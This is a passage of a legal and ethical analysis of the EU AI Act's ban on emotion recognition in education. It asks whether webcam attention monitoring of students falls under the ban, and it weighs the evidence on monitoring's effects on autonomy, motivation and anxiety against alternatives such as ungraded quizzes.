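Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €700,000. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a state university may risk much less than the company that sold it the software.

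### Why lawmakers singled out schools and workplaces

Recital 44, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, gives three reasons for the ban: weak science, intrusion and unequal power.

On the science, it notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person is not consistent. It criticises the systems for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three tests to facial expressions in a review that the Commission's guidelines cite. Wolfsen, the head of the Dutch authority, similarly says in Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties* that a fast heartbeat is not always a sign of fear, nor a loud voice a sign of anger.

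The recital also describes emotion recognition as a potential intrusion on people's rights, which under the guidelines include privacy, dignity and freedom of thought. The ban covers only schools and workplaces because power is unequal there. Students, for example, depend on their university for a degree. A shop may still use software to judge whether customers are annoyed, subject to other laws, because they can usually go elsewhere.

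Better technology would address only the first of these reasons. Article 5(1)(f) has no accuracy threshold, so it bans a boredom detector that is right 99% of the time as well as one that is right half the time.

### Why consent makes no difference

The article has no exception for consent either. A university that runs a boredom detector breaks the law even if it makes refusal as easy and safe as possible. In the Skellefteå case, the Swedish authority had to explain why pupils could not freely agree and why a roll call would have been enough, but an authority enforcing Article 5(1)(f) doesn't have to explain either point.

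Safeguards such as keeping the video on the student's laptop or deleting the results after the lesson do not make a banned system lawful. The employment chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes a banned system as unlawful "irrespective of any safeguards". The article of the AI Act that bans emotion inference at work also bans it in education, so the same reasoning should apply to students.

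A student's choice can still matter, because it affects whether an education institution is involved. In an example from the European Commission, an online language course uses emotion recognition. People can legally use the course outside an education institution, but an institution may not require its students to use it. The example doesn't cover a university that only recommends the course or offers it as an optional extra. If the university runs the software itself, the ban probably applies, since the guidelines prohibit institutions from inferring students' interest and attention and don't mention whether the students had a choice.

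It is also unclear how the ban applies to a tool that shows its result only to the student. In its draft guidelines of 2026, the European Commission counts a smartwatch that tells its wearer they seem sad or bored as emotion recognition, even if nobody else sees the result. The 2025 guidelines, however, allow emotion recognition in role-play, for example when training actors or teachers, provided the results can't affect the student's evaluation or certification. This exception is weak support for a university that wants to defend a private boredom prompt during lectures as equally harmless. Actors in training are practising how to show emotions, so feedback on them is part of the lesson, but a chemistry student's expression is unrelated to the subject being taught.

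### Whether attention is an emotion

The Act does not mention attention. Recital 18 lists emotions such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, and the European Commission says the list is not exhaustive and the concept should be read broadly. In ordinary usage, boredom is a feeling, but attention is closer to a mental activity, since it means concentrating on one thing instead of another. A student can pay close attention or drift off while happy, frightened or feeling nothing much.

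The guidelines still give several reasons to think the ban covers attention. They name monitoring learners' attention or engagement as a use of emotion recognition, and they prohibit an institution from using an emotion recognition system to "infer the interest and attention of students". An example about employees treats boredom and lack of concentration together. Another example, about software that detects students talking to each other during online lectures, lists "interest" alongside anxiousness as an emotion.

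But the sentence on interest and attention may mean either that inferring attention from a student's face is always emotion recognition, or that a school must not use emotions as a clue to attention. The second reading would leave the school free to estimate attention in some other way. The sentence begins with "an emotion recognition AI system", so it assumes that the system recognises emotions, which a developer of an attention monitor would dispute.

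Official summaries have not resolved whether the ban covers attention monitoring that does not infer emotions. The *Prohibited practices* page of Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists "An AI system that monitors the attention of students and/or teachers" as an example of a banned system. This example does not mention emotions, so taken literally it could cover a program that only checks where students are looking. But EPALE, the EU's platform for adult learning, describes the ban as covering assessment of attention and motivation "through the recognition of emotions". The German page says it is based on the Commission's guidelines, so its shorter wording may be a simplification rather than a deliberate extension of the ban.

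Other examples from the Commission suggest that some ways of measuring attention are not emotion recognition. A university may track where students look during an online exam to check whether they are using unauthorised material, because the system doesn't infer emotions. If the software were also used to detect anxiety, the ban would apply. The Commission's draft guidelines also exclude from emotion recognition a system that uses a driver's face, posture and gaze to detect when the driver "loses focus". Their examples of lost focus are drowsiness, falling asleep and sudden illness, which are physical states and so not emotions under the Act.

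A developer could try to use the driver example to present an attention monitor as a fatigue detector. The KAIST prototype, for instance, measures how far the eyelids droop, which is also a sign of tiredness. But that description would be hard to defend, because the prototype was trained on students' reports about their attention and showed lecturers a graph of attention. Renaming the result doesn't help much either, since the guidelines warn against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an "attitude".

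The purpose of the ban is a reason to read it as covering attention as well. Software that judges attention from a face has the same scientific weaknesses as software that judges boredom, it observes the student just as closely, and the same lecturer may act on the result. The main argument against this reading is that lawmakers chose the word "emotions", and a company that risks a fine of 7% of its turnover should be able to tell from the law what it must not sell.

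The most convincing view is that whether the ban covers an attention monitor depends on how the system reaches its result. A system that uses facial expressions to decide whether a student seems interested is inferring an emotion, whatever the result is called, while one that only records that the student is looking at the lower left of a slide is not. Systems that learn to separate "attentive" from "inattentive" faces without any intermediate label fall between the two. One example is the mind-wandering detector built by Bodonhelyi and colleagues, which relies on the internal numbers of an emotion-recognition program. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the ban covers.

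### Two definitions of biometric data

The AI Act and the GDPR both define biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR also requires that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person, but the AI Act does not. A record of how often a student's eyelids droop would therefore be biometric data under the AI Act, but probably only ordinary personal data under the GDPR, since many students blink in much the same way.

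The European Commission concludes that each definition applies under its own law. Its guidelines list eye tracking, gait, heartbeats and typing rhythm as sources of biometric data, and a system can record typing rhythm without a camera. Removing the video from a system therefore doesn't take it outside the ban. The ban depends on whether the software infers an emotion from the student's body or behaviour, and facial landmarks and gaze coordinates are still information about both.

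The Dutch authority disagrees about the definition of biometric data and, according to DataGuidance, would interpret the term in the AI Act in light of the GDPR. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that Recital 14 of the Act calls for this and that the Commission seems to have disregarded it. If the GDPR's definition applied, many systems that read emotions but can't identify anyone would be legal. The Commission responds in its 2026 draft by citing the same recital, which it takes to show that the Act also covers biometric data used for purposes other than identification.

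The Commission's position fits the purpose of the ban better. Most of the harm from a boredom detector comes from the judgment about the student, and the school already knows who the student is. An identification requirement would exempt some detectors for a reason unrelated to that harm.

Even the Dutch interpretation may not help a developer who removes the video, because the software on the student's laptop still uses a picture of the student's face, which can identify them, to reach its result. When the European Commission classifies high-risk systems, it assesses a system divided into several parts as a whole, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting it up. The same approach would treat the software on the laptop and the server as one system, even if a developer argued that only the data sent to the server counts. That data might also identify someone, since researchers have told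 people apart by their eye movements.

The GDPR's extra conditions for biometric data still apply only to systems whose data meets that law's narrower definition. A gaze score that doesn't identify anyone can therefore count as biometric data under the AI Act but as ordinary personal data under the GDPR.

### Applying the ban to three designs

The table applies the conditions to three designs, assuming that a university in the EU uses each one in its online lessons:

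| Condition | Boredom labels from faces | Class-level score from gaze | Presence check that rewinds a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in education | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works from biometric data | Yes | Yes, if eye tracking counts | Yes |
| Infers an emotion | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Judges an individual | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Has a medical or safety purpose | No | No | No |

The system that Intel and Class planned would almost certainly be illegal. It would have labelled students as bored from their faces, and the European Commission lists "bored" among the emotions in its smartwatch example. Adding information about the exercise on the screen wouldn't make it legal, because the guidelines recognise that a system can infer an emotion partly from other data. The Act defines emotion recognition by the system's purpose, so software meant to detect boredom is covered even if the company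 admits that its labels are unreliable. Software may count how often a student frowns, but it may not infer from the frowns that the student is bored. The label "confused" is open to some argument, because it describes a state of understanding at least as much as a feeling.

Sharma and colleagues' gaze tool is much harder to classify. It measures whether students look at the same part of the screen and does not use their expressions, which makes it similar to the exam software that the European Commission allows. However, the exam software checks for forbidden material, while the gaze tool is meant to tell a teacher whether the class is attentive, which is what the German regulator's example describes.

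The guidelines say that a system that measures the general noise and mood of a crowd doesn't infer the emotions of a particular person. The 2026 draft is stricter about cameras at a concert, because they examine individual people's faces and voices to work out the mood of the audience. The gaze tool is somewhere between these cases, because it collects each student's gaze separately, like the cameras, but calculates attention only for the class as a whole. A version that first marked each student as attentive or inattentive and then reported a percentage would be closer to the concert cameras, even though the teacher would see the same kind of figure.

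ViBe's checks on presence and identity are outside the ban because they don't infer emotions. The ban would apply to a feature that rewound the video when a learner looked bored. The severity of the penalty for the learner doesn't matter, so Article 5(1)(f) allows a presence check that sends a learner back to the start after two seconds but forbids a boredom detector that only suggests a break. A European university that copied ViBe would still have to justify its face matching under the GDPR, which eCampus tried and failed to do.

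### The rules for systems that are not banned

Below the bans, the AI Act has a category of "high-risk" systems, which are legal but have to meet strict requirements. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list as amended in July 2026. In education it includes systems intended to:

- decide who gets into an institution or course;
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
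- assess what level of education a student should receive;
- detect prohibited behaviour during tests.

None of these mentions attention. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, learning analytics that track students' engagement and give teachers "insights" should not count as high-risk. Class's engagement score, which is based on participation, would probably fit that description.

An attention-monitoring system could become high-risk if its score counted towards a participation mark. In one of the draft's examples, a learning assistant is high-risk because teachers also use the reports it writes for students when deciding final grades. The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a company can avoid the high-risk classification by selling a dashboard for feedback only. However, a school that then used the dashboard for a high-risk purpose would take on the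 provider's legal duties under Article 25 of the Act.

Emotion recognition that the ban doesn't cover is normally classified as high-risk, whether it is in a medical device used in a school or a language course that someone chooses to take at home. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles individuals. Leaving the final decision to a teacher isn't enough to change the classification.

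The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate. These duties would address some of the problems with attention scores, especially the lack of evidence on how well they work for students who were not in the training data. But a presence check like ViBe's could avoid both these duties and the ban. The list of high-risk systems excludes software that only confirms a person's identity, and the rule on prohibited behaviour applies only during tests.

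The high-risk rules have not yet started. They were due to apply to education from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). In November, Rijo still gave that date for the start of the checks that organisations using AI must carry out (*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, 2026).

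According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A state university that counts as a public authority could therefore use an older system for several more years before the requirements apply to it.

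The delay does not affect the ban on emotion recognition in education, which took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. Transparency rules have also applied since 2 August 2026, as Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. Under Article 50(3), an organisation that legally uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. Covert use is therefore generally illegal even where emotion recognition is allowed.

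The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and scheduled the final version for the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*. The examples about engagement and grades could still change.

### Enforcement

Authorities have been able to impose the AI Act's fines since August 2025, six months after the ban took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum discusses an earlier precedent under the GDPR. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and stressed that employees were vulnerable because they were subordinate to the bank.

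The Hungarian authority treated the voice recordings as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data, and still found the analysis unlawful. A data protection authority could take the same approach to an attention monitor without deciding whether attention is an emotion or whether gaze coordinates are biometric. The GDPR may therefore be easier to use against these systems than the ban, although only the GDPR requires the authority to weigh the interests on both sides.

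### Too narrow or too broad

In a letter to the Dutch authorities, Amnesty International (2025) and other groups called for a much broader ban, covering emotion recognition in every context that affects people's human rights. The EU's own data protection bodies had also favored a broader ban. In a joint opinion on the draft Act, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, they called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended prohibiting it, with exceptions such as health and research.

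The ban has gaps within education too. It doesn't cover software that infers a student's mood from written messages, though a wrong inference from text could do as much harm as a wrong inference from a face. The Future of Privacy Forum also points out that the Act defines emotion recognition as covering both emotions and intentions, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission and the Dutch authority both read the ban as covering intentions. If a court disagreed, a university could perhaps use students' faces to predict who was about to drop out.

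Others worry that the ban is too broad, or at least too vague. BABL AI's *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* summarises responses to a consultation by the Dutch authority. Some respondents saw possible benefits in emotion recognition, including more personalised learning, and respondents also complained of unclear definitions. A developer who can't tell whether the ban treats attention as an emotion may abandon a harmless tool, such as one that shows a lecturer roughly how many students are looking at the slide.

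The case for a broad ban is strongest for scores that reach a teacher. Students can't easily refuse them or prove them wrong, and a ban with an exception for consent would leave each student to resist the university alone. The case is weaker for a tool that an adult student switches on and whose results nobody else sees. The evidence that such a tool would help is still thin, so students lose little from the ban for now. If the tools improve, lawmakers could add an exception for results that stay with the student, modelled on the role-play example. They would also need to stop universities from requiring students to use the tool or asking to see what it had recorded.

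## Autonomy and the comparison with a teacher's glance

A student might object to having software check their attention all lesson, even if the monitor complied with European law, sent no video and made few mistakes. Supporters of monitoring reply that teachers have always checked whether students are paying attention.

### The case for restoring the teacher's eye

In their study of ViBe, Meenakshi V and colleagues give the fullest version of this defence. They describe the classroom as arranged for attention, with a fixed timetable, other people working, and a teacher who notices when a student looks away and draws their attention back. A student at home has only the lesson, on the same device that delivers their notifications. So they propose that the webcam do "what the teacher's eye once did".

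The defence of webcam monitoring is strongest for students who struggle with self-regulation, the ability to plan, monitor and control their own learning. Meenakshi V and colleagues cite a study of 4,831 learners on six open online courses, in which these skills predicted who reached their goals. Leaving everyone alone therefore favours students who already know how to study, because it takes help away from those who relied on a teacher to keep them on track.

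Some evidence suggests that software can help. The ViBe researchers summarise an experiment in which Hutt and colleagues used eye trackers to detect mind wandering in 287 high-school students and prompted them to re-engage. Attention and retention improved for some students. But they were in a classroom with special equipment and a teacher, so the experiment didn't test whether software could replace the teacher.

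The rest of the evidence shows more clearly that some students need help than that monitoring would provide it. Students who regulate their own learning poorly do worse, but that doesn't mean watching them would help. Meenakshi V and colleagues also note that studies repeatedly link dropout from online courses to motivation, time management and a lack of interaction. Detecting that a student has turned their head doesn't provide the missing interaction.

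Voluntary monitoring may also fail to reach the students it is meant to help. Hauff and the other designers of IntelliEye found that the 35 learners who used it in three or more sessions had a median quiz score of 7 and had spent about 540 minutes on the course platform, compared with 3 and 95 minutes for those who never used it. Some of the gap in time is automatic, because regular users had to attend at least three sessions to count as such. Still, they don't seem to be the struggling students in the defenders' argument.

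### Comparing a glance with a monitor

The table compares a teacher in a classroom with three of the systems:

| | Teacher | ViBe | IntelliEye, during its trial | Gaze-coordinate tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it checks | Now and then | Throughout each video | Four times a second | Throughout the lesson |
| What remains afterwards | The teacher's memory | Flags and webcam snapshots | A log of lapses | Gaze data, with no set time limit |
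| Who learns of a lapse | Teacher, perhaps classmates | Learner and instructors | Learner and researchers | Teacher, for the whole class only |
| Whether the student can explain | Usually, at once | No | No, but can switch it off | No individual result to explain |
| What follows | A look or a question | Often a restarted video | A pause, bell or red border | An alert to the teacher |

A teacher of 30 students who spent half of a 50-minute lesson looking at individual faces could give each student 50 seconds. IntelliEye would check each student 12,000 times in the same lesson. Checking this often changes the standard students have to meet. A teacher notices a few lapses, mostly long or obvious ones, and students recover from the rest by themselves. Mind wandering is so common that an accurate detector would catch even the best student in the class many times a lesson.

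Teachers also forget, and by Friday few could say who looked out of the window on Monday, whereas a database can add up a term of such moments for someone who was never in the lesson. Forgetting isn't always fairer, though, because a teacher who decides in September that a pupil is lazy may keep that impression all year, and the pupil can't inspect it. A record that students could read and correct might be an improvement, but ViBe's learners can't dispute a flag.

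Teachers make different mistakes, so a student who looks bored to one lecturer may look thoughtful to the next. But if a whole university uses one program that loses track of eyes behind glasses, the same students may be wrongly flagged as inattentive in every course.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains why it matters who else sees the result. Each setting has its own norms about who may share what information, and breaking those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. When a student's yawn is recorded in a software company's database, the information leaves the lesson, where it would have stayed if only the teacher had noticed it.

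A student who sees a teacher look up can guess what the teacher saw and point to the notebook they were writing in. A webcam light stays on all lesson and doesn't show which movement was counted as inattention. Chowdhury and Khan (2026), in *Evaluation in the Age of AI*, describe eye-tracking webcams in exams as "panoptic", after Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Students under an attention monitor have a slightly different problem, because they know it is always checking but not what it will count as inattention.

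A teacher's glance usually has small consequences, and the ViBe researchers themselves contrast a teacher's proportionate response with a restarted video. A teacher can also ask what is wrong. In *Automated empathy in education*, McStay reports that Chinese trials of emotion monitoring in classrooms were unpopular with teachers and students, partly because the results gave them nothing to act on. A low reading didn't show whether the material or the delivery was boring.

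The comparison holds for the aim of monitoring and for some designs. Few people think a teacher wrongs a student by noticing that their attention has drifted, and a red border on the student's own screen can be kinder than a question in front of 30 classmates. A tool that gave only the student a mild alert and stored no data would be close to a glance. IntelliEye would nearly fit this description if it did not keep the log its designers needed for their research. A system that stores each student's lapses and shares them with others is more like an observer who sits beside the student all term taking notes.

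### The autonomy objection

The objection about autonomy would apply even if the scores were accurate. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Students who know that software is scoring their attention will try to look attentive.
2. Looking attentive takes effort and can get in the way of learning.
3. Part of education is learning to direct one's own attention, which includes noticing a lapse and recovering from it without a prompt.
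4. Students get less practice at this if software catches their lapses for them.
5. Scoring attention can therefore damage the learning and self-control that it should support.

There is good reason to believe the first premise. McStay cites a report by the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 that students feigned interest to earn rewards from the Class Care System, which Hanwang Education developed for Chinese classrooms. Even eye movements change when people know they are being tracked. Wong and Stephen, in *Eye tracker as an implied social presence*, found that people who believed the equipment was recording their gaze looked less at models' chests and waists than people who didn't know about the recording. A lecture slide is less embarrassing to look at, so the effect in a lesson may be much smaller.

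Sharma and colleagues accept the first premise and see it as a benefit: they want their gaze-coordinate tool to make students "self-conscious". That could help if it prompts a student to close a social media page, but it can also turn a student's thoughts to their own face. Plant and Ryan (1985), in *Intrinsic motivation and the effects of self‐consciousness, self‐awareness, and ego‐involvement*, found that both video surveillance and a mirror reduced people's intrinsic motivation, their willingness to do something for its own sake. Many video calls show students their own image throughout the lesson, as a mirror would.

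The second premise depends on what the software rewards. Das and colleagues cite several studies in which students participated actively in an online class while hardly looking at the screen. If a gaze score penalises these students, they can raise it only by giving up a way of participating that was working.

The third premise draws on a distinction between autonomous and controlled actions from *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987). People act autonomously when they endorse what they are doing as their own choice. Their actions are controlled when they act deliberately but under pressure, as when a student keeps looking at a slide only to avoid an alert.

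A defender can fairly reply that schools already put pressure on students. Deci and Ryan's review found that rewards, deadlines and evaluation also tend to reduce intrinsic motivation, so an objection to every form of control would rule out much of ordinary schooling. The better objection is that an attention score controls more of a student's behavior than a deadline does. A student with an essay due on Friday can still decide when to think about it and where to look while thinking.

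Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a right to mental privacy in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017). They focused mainly on data from the brain, but critics of attention monitoring can extend the idea to software that infers thoughts or feelings from a face. McStay similarly argues that people need "mental and emotional reserve" to flourish, and that better technology would not remove this objection.

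McStay would not exempt class-level scores either. He argues that groups as well as individuals can have a claim to privacy, and that students may censor themselves under constant observation even when the results don't name them. The second argument is more convincing for lessons because it concerns what students do when they know the camera is on. But students have less reason to perform for a score they share with 29 others.

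The fourth premise is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Garshi, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Smart technology in the classroom*, reviewed 99 articles in detail and found comparatively little attention to the side effects of constant monitoring. Neglect of self-monitoring was among the main concerns in the literature, but this does not show that constant monitoring causes it.

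Meenakshi V and colleagues would answer that ViBe is a scaffold, a support that lets learners do what they can't yet do alone. That is a reasonable way to teach a skill if the course eventually removes the support. A course could check less often as a learner improved, then test whether the learner kept concentrating without the checks. If the monitoring stays the same until the last video, learners may finish the course without learning to concentrate on their own.

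### What being watched does to students

The experiments on motivation bear most closely on the autonomy objection. In one that Deci and Ryan review, Lepper and Greene (1975) gave 80 children aged four and five a new activity and told some of them that a television camera would monitor how they did. Two weeks later, those children showed less interest in the activity in their own classroom. Plant and Ryan's results for college students are consistent with this.

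Other researchers found that surveillance by a person in the room also reduced motivation. This supports the objection to monitoring, but also the comparison with teachers, since a teacher who hovers may do similar harm. The effect also requires some interest to begin with, so a student who attends a compulsory lecture only for the credit may have little interest to lose.

Most research on anxiety is about exams. In *The fear of big brother* (2022), Conijn and colleagues surveyed 1,760 students from 105 courses. According to the ViBe researchers' summary, proctoring raised test anxiety but did not affect performance.

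McClure Brenchley, Merges and Sabourin (2026), in *Watching you watching me*, did find an effect on performance. They compared sections of three online psychology courses (112 students in all) that had a proctored first exam with sections that had no proctoring. Proctored students scored lower, and anxiety accounted for part of the difference. The gap also appeared in open-book exams, where students could look up answers anyway, which counts against the usual explanation that proctoring stops cheating. The study is small and the researchers presented it as a conference poster, so it doesn't outweigh the larger survey.

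False flags may add to the anxiety. Woldeab and Brothen (2021) surveyed 237 undergraduates who had taken exams with the proctoring program Proctorio, and report anxiety and fear of being wrongly flagged (*Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*). Students interviewed in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) disliked being watched while they were anxious, and their accounts suggest that being watched made them more anxious. Most of them had test anxiety even without proctoring, so it is hard to tell how much of their anxiety the proctoring caused.

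Monitoring may cause less anxiety in an ordinary lesson than in an exam, because there is no single high-stakes mark or suspicion of cheating, but it lasts for a whole course. Research on lessons can't settle which difference matters more, because it mostly concerns video watched by other people rather than analysed by software. *Association of scopophobia with online learning fatigue among medical students in Brazil* links fear of being looked at with exhaustion from video classes, but does not show whether one causes the other. Students in *“Seeing and Being Seen” or Just “Seeing” in a Smart Classroom Context* reported shame and a feeling of being watched, but also better communication.

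In *The camera’s double-edged sword*, Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 trainee teachers in China to give a ten-minute online lesson with the camera on or off, and 66 took part. Those on camera reported much more stress (3.40 compared with 2.10 on a five-point scale), but experts rated their lessons higher (90.67 compared with 86.55). The experts could see gestures and expressions only when the camera was on, which may explain the better ratings. The participants were also teaching, and an audience may help a speaker in a way that it does not help a listener.

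Four of these seven studies of anxiety or discomfort concern exams, and the other three concern cameras without attention software. None compares students in ordinary online lessons with and without an attention score. Chowdhury and Khan are therefore too confident when they write that research "consistently demonstrates" that heavy surveillance suppresses creativity and deep thinking, and they cite no study for the claim. Deci and Ryan describe experiments in which surveillance made people's work less creative, but the results on exam performance conflict.

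### Children and adult students

The case for monitoring and the case against it are both stronger for young children. They have had less practice at managing their attention, and schools have a duty to supervise them. A teacher who ignored a distracted seven-year-old for an hour would be doing the job badly. But young children are still learning to manage their own attention, which is the skill the autonomy objection is about, and they are less able than older students to understand or challenge a score.

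McStay adds that software is especially poor at reading children's expressions, because children are still learning to express emotions. He also cites the United Nations' 2021 General Comment No. 25 on children's rights in the digital world, which treats emotion analytics as an interference with children's privacy and freedom of thought.

Teachers can be harsh when they watch students themselves. Pupils quoted in *Webcams and Social Interaction During Online Classes* complained that teachers who suspected cheating made them close their eyes and put their hands behind their backs. One tenth-grade girl called this "torturing students". These teachers were using ordinary video calls, so defenders who compare monitoring to a watchful teacher sometimes assume that teachers are gentler than they are.

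Adult students have usually chosen their course, and many can skip a lecture, read the textbook and still pass. A university that allows this has little reason to insist on their attention in the lectures they do attend. The case for supervision is stronger where a profession requires a set number of training hours, but even then students are usually required only to attend.

An adult may choose a strict monitoring tool, much as people install programs that block social media while they work. Deci and Ryan cite an experiment in which college students who chose their own puzzles and how long to spend on each were more motivated afterwards than students who had no choice. The same attention alert could therefore support one student's autonomy and undermine another's, depending on who decided to switch it on. A school could let older teenagers make more of these decisions as they approach adulthood.

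### Helping students without monitoring them

Short quizzes are the alternative with the best evidence. In *Interpolated memory tests reduce mind wandering and improve learning of online lectures* (2013), Szpunar, Khan and Schacter divided a 21-minute lecture into four parts and gave some students a brief memory test after each. These students' minds wandered less, and they took more notes and learned more than students who had no such tests. They were also less anxious about the final test, whereas proctoring tends to make students more anxious.

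Quizzes have drawbacks too. Deci and Ryan report that people who learn in order to pass a test become less interested in learning for its own sake, so frequent quizzes should probably carry no marks. A wrong answer also doesn't show whether the student was distracted or found the material hard, but the student needs another explanation either way.

Polls and spoken questions cost less than webcam attention monitoring, and a lecturer can use them to find out which step confused students, something an attention score can't show. An anonymous poll also reaches students who stay silent when the lecturer asks the class aloud.

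Students can also report confusion without waiting to be asked. *Peer attention enhances student learning* (2023) presents CogTeach, a system that lets students click on the part of a slide they don't understand. It records the time and position of each click, so a lecturer could find the exact formula that confused them. CogTeach also tracks gaze by webcam and treats a missing face as inattention, but the clicks would work without the camera. However, a student who has stopped listening is unlikely to click on anything.

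Davis and colleagues tried weekly feedback for students who struggle over a whole course. According to Hauff and the other designers of IntelliEye, the feedback showed learners how their time on the platform and test scores compared with those of people who had passed an earlier run of the course, and significantly more learners finished. The method uses only records the platform already has about each learner, and nobody has to guess what the learner was thinking. Davis's team also tried a weaker method, an ungraded weekly question about study plans, but very few learners answered it.

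A score that only the student sees is still monitoring, but it avoids most of the pressure that comes from a teacher's judgment. It also doesn't have to interrupt the lesson. *AttentiveLearn* (2026) describes a system that uses attention data from virtual-reality lectures to personalise the quizzes students take afterwards. The researchers tested it with 36 participants in an optional statistics course. Their university's ethics board did not let them offer credit, because the experiment might have biased students' academic results.

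Students can't use quizzes or weekly feedback to notice that their mind has wandered at the moment it happens. A student who wants that help has a reason to choose a private alert, if it is accurate enough to be worth the interruptions. A teacher can find out whether the class understood by asking the students.
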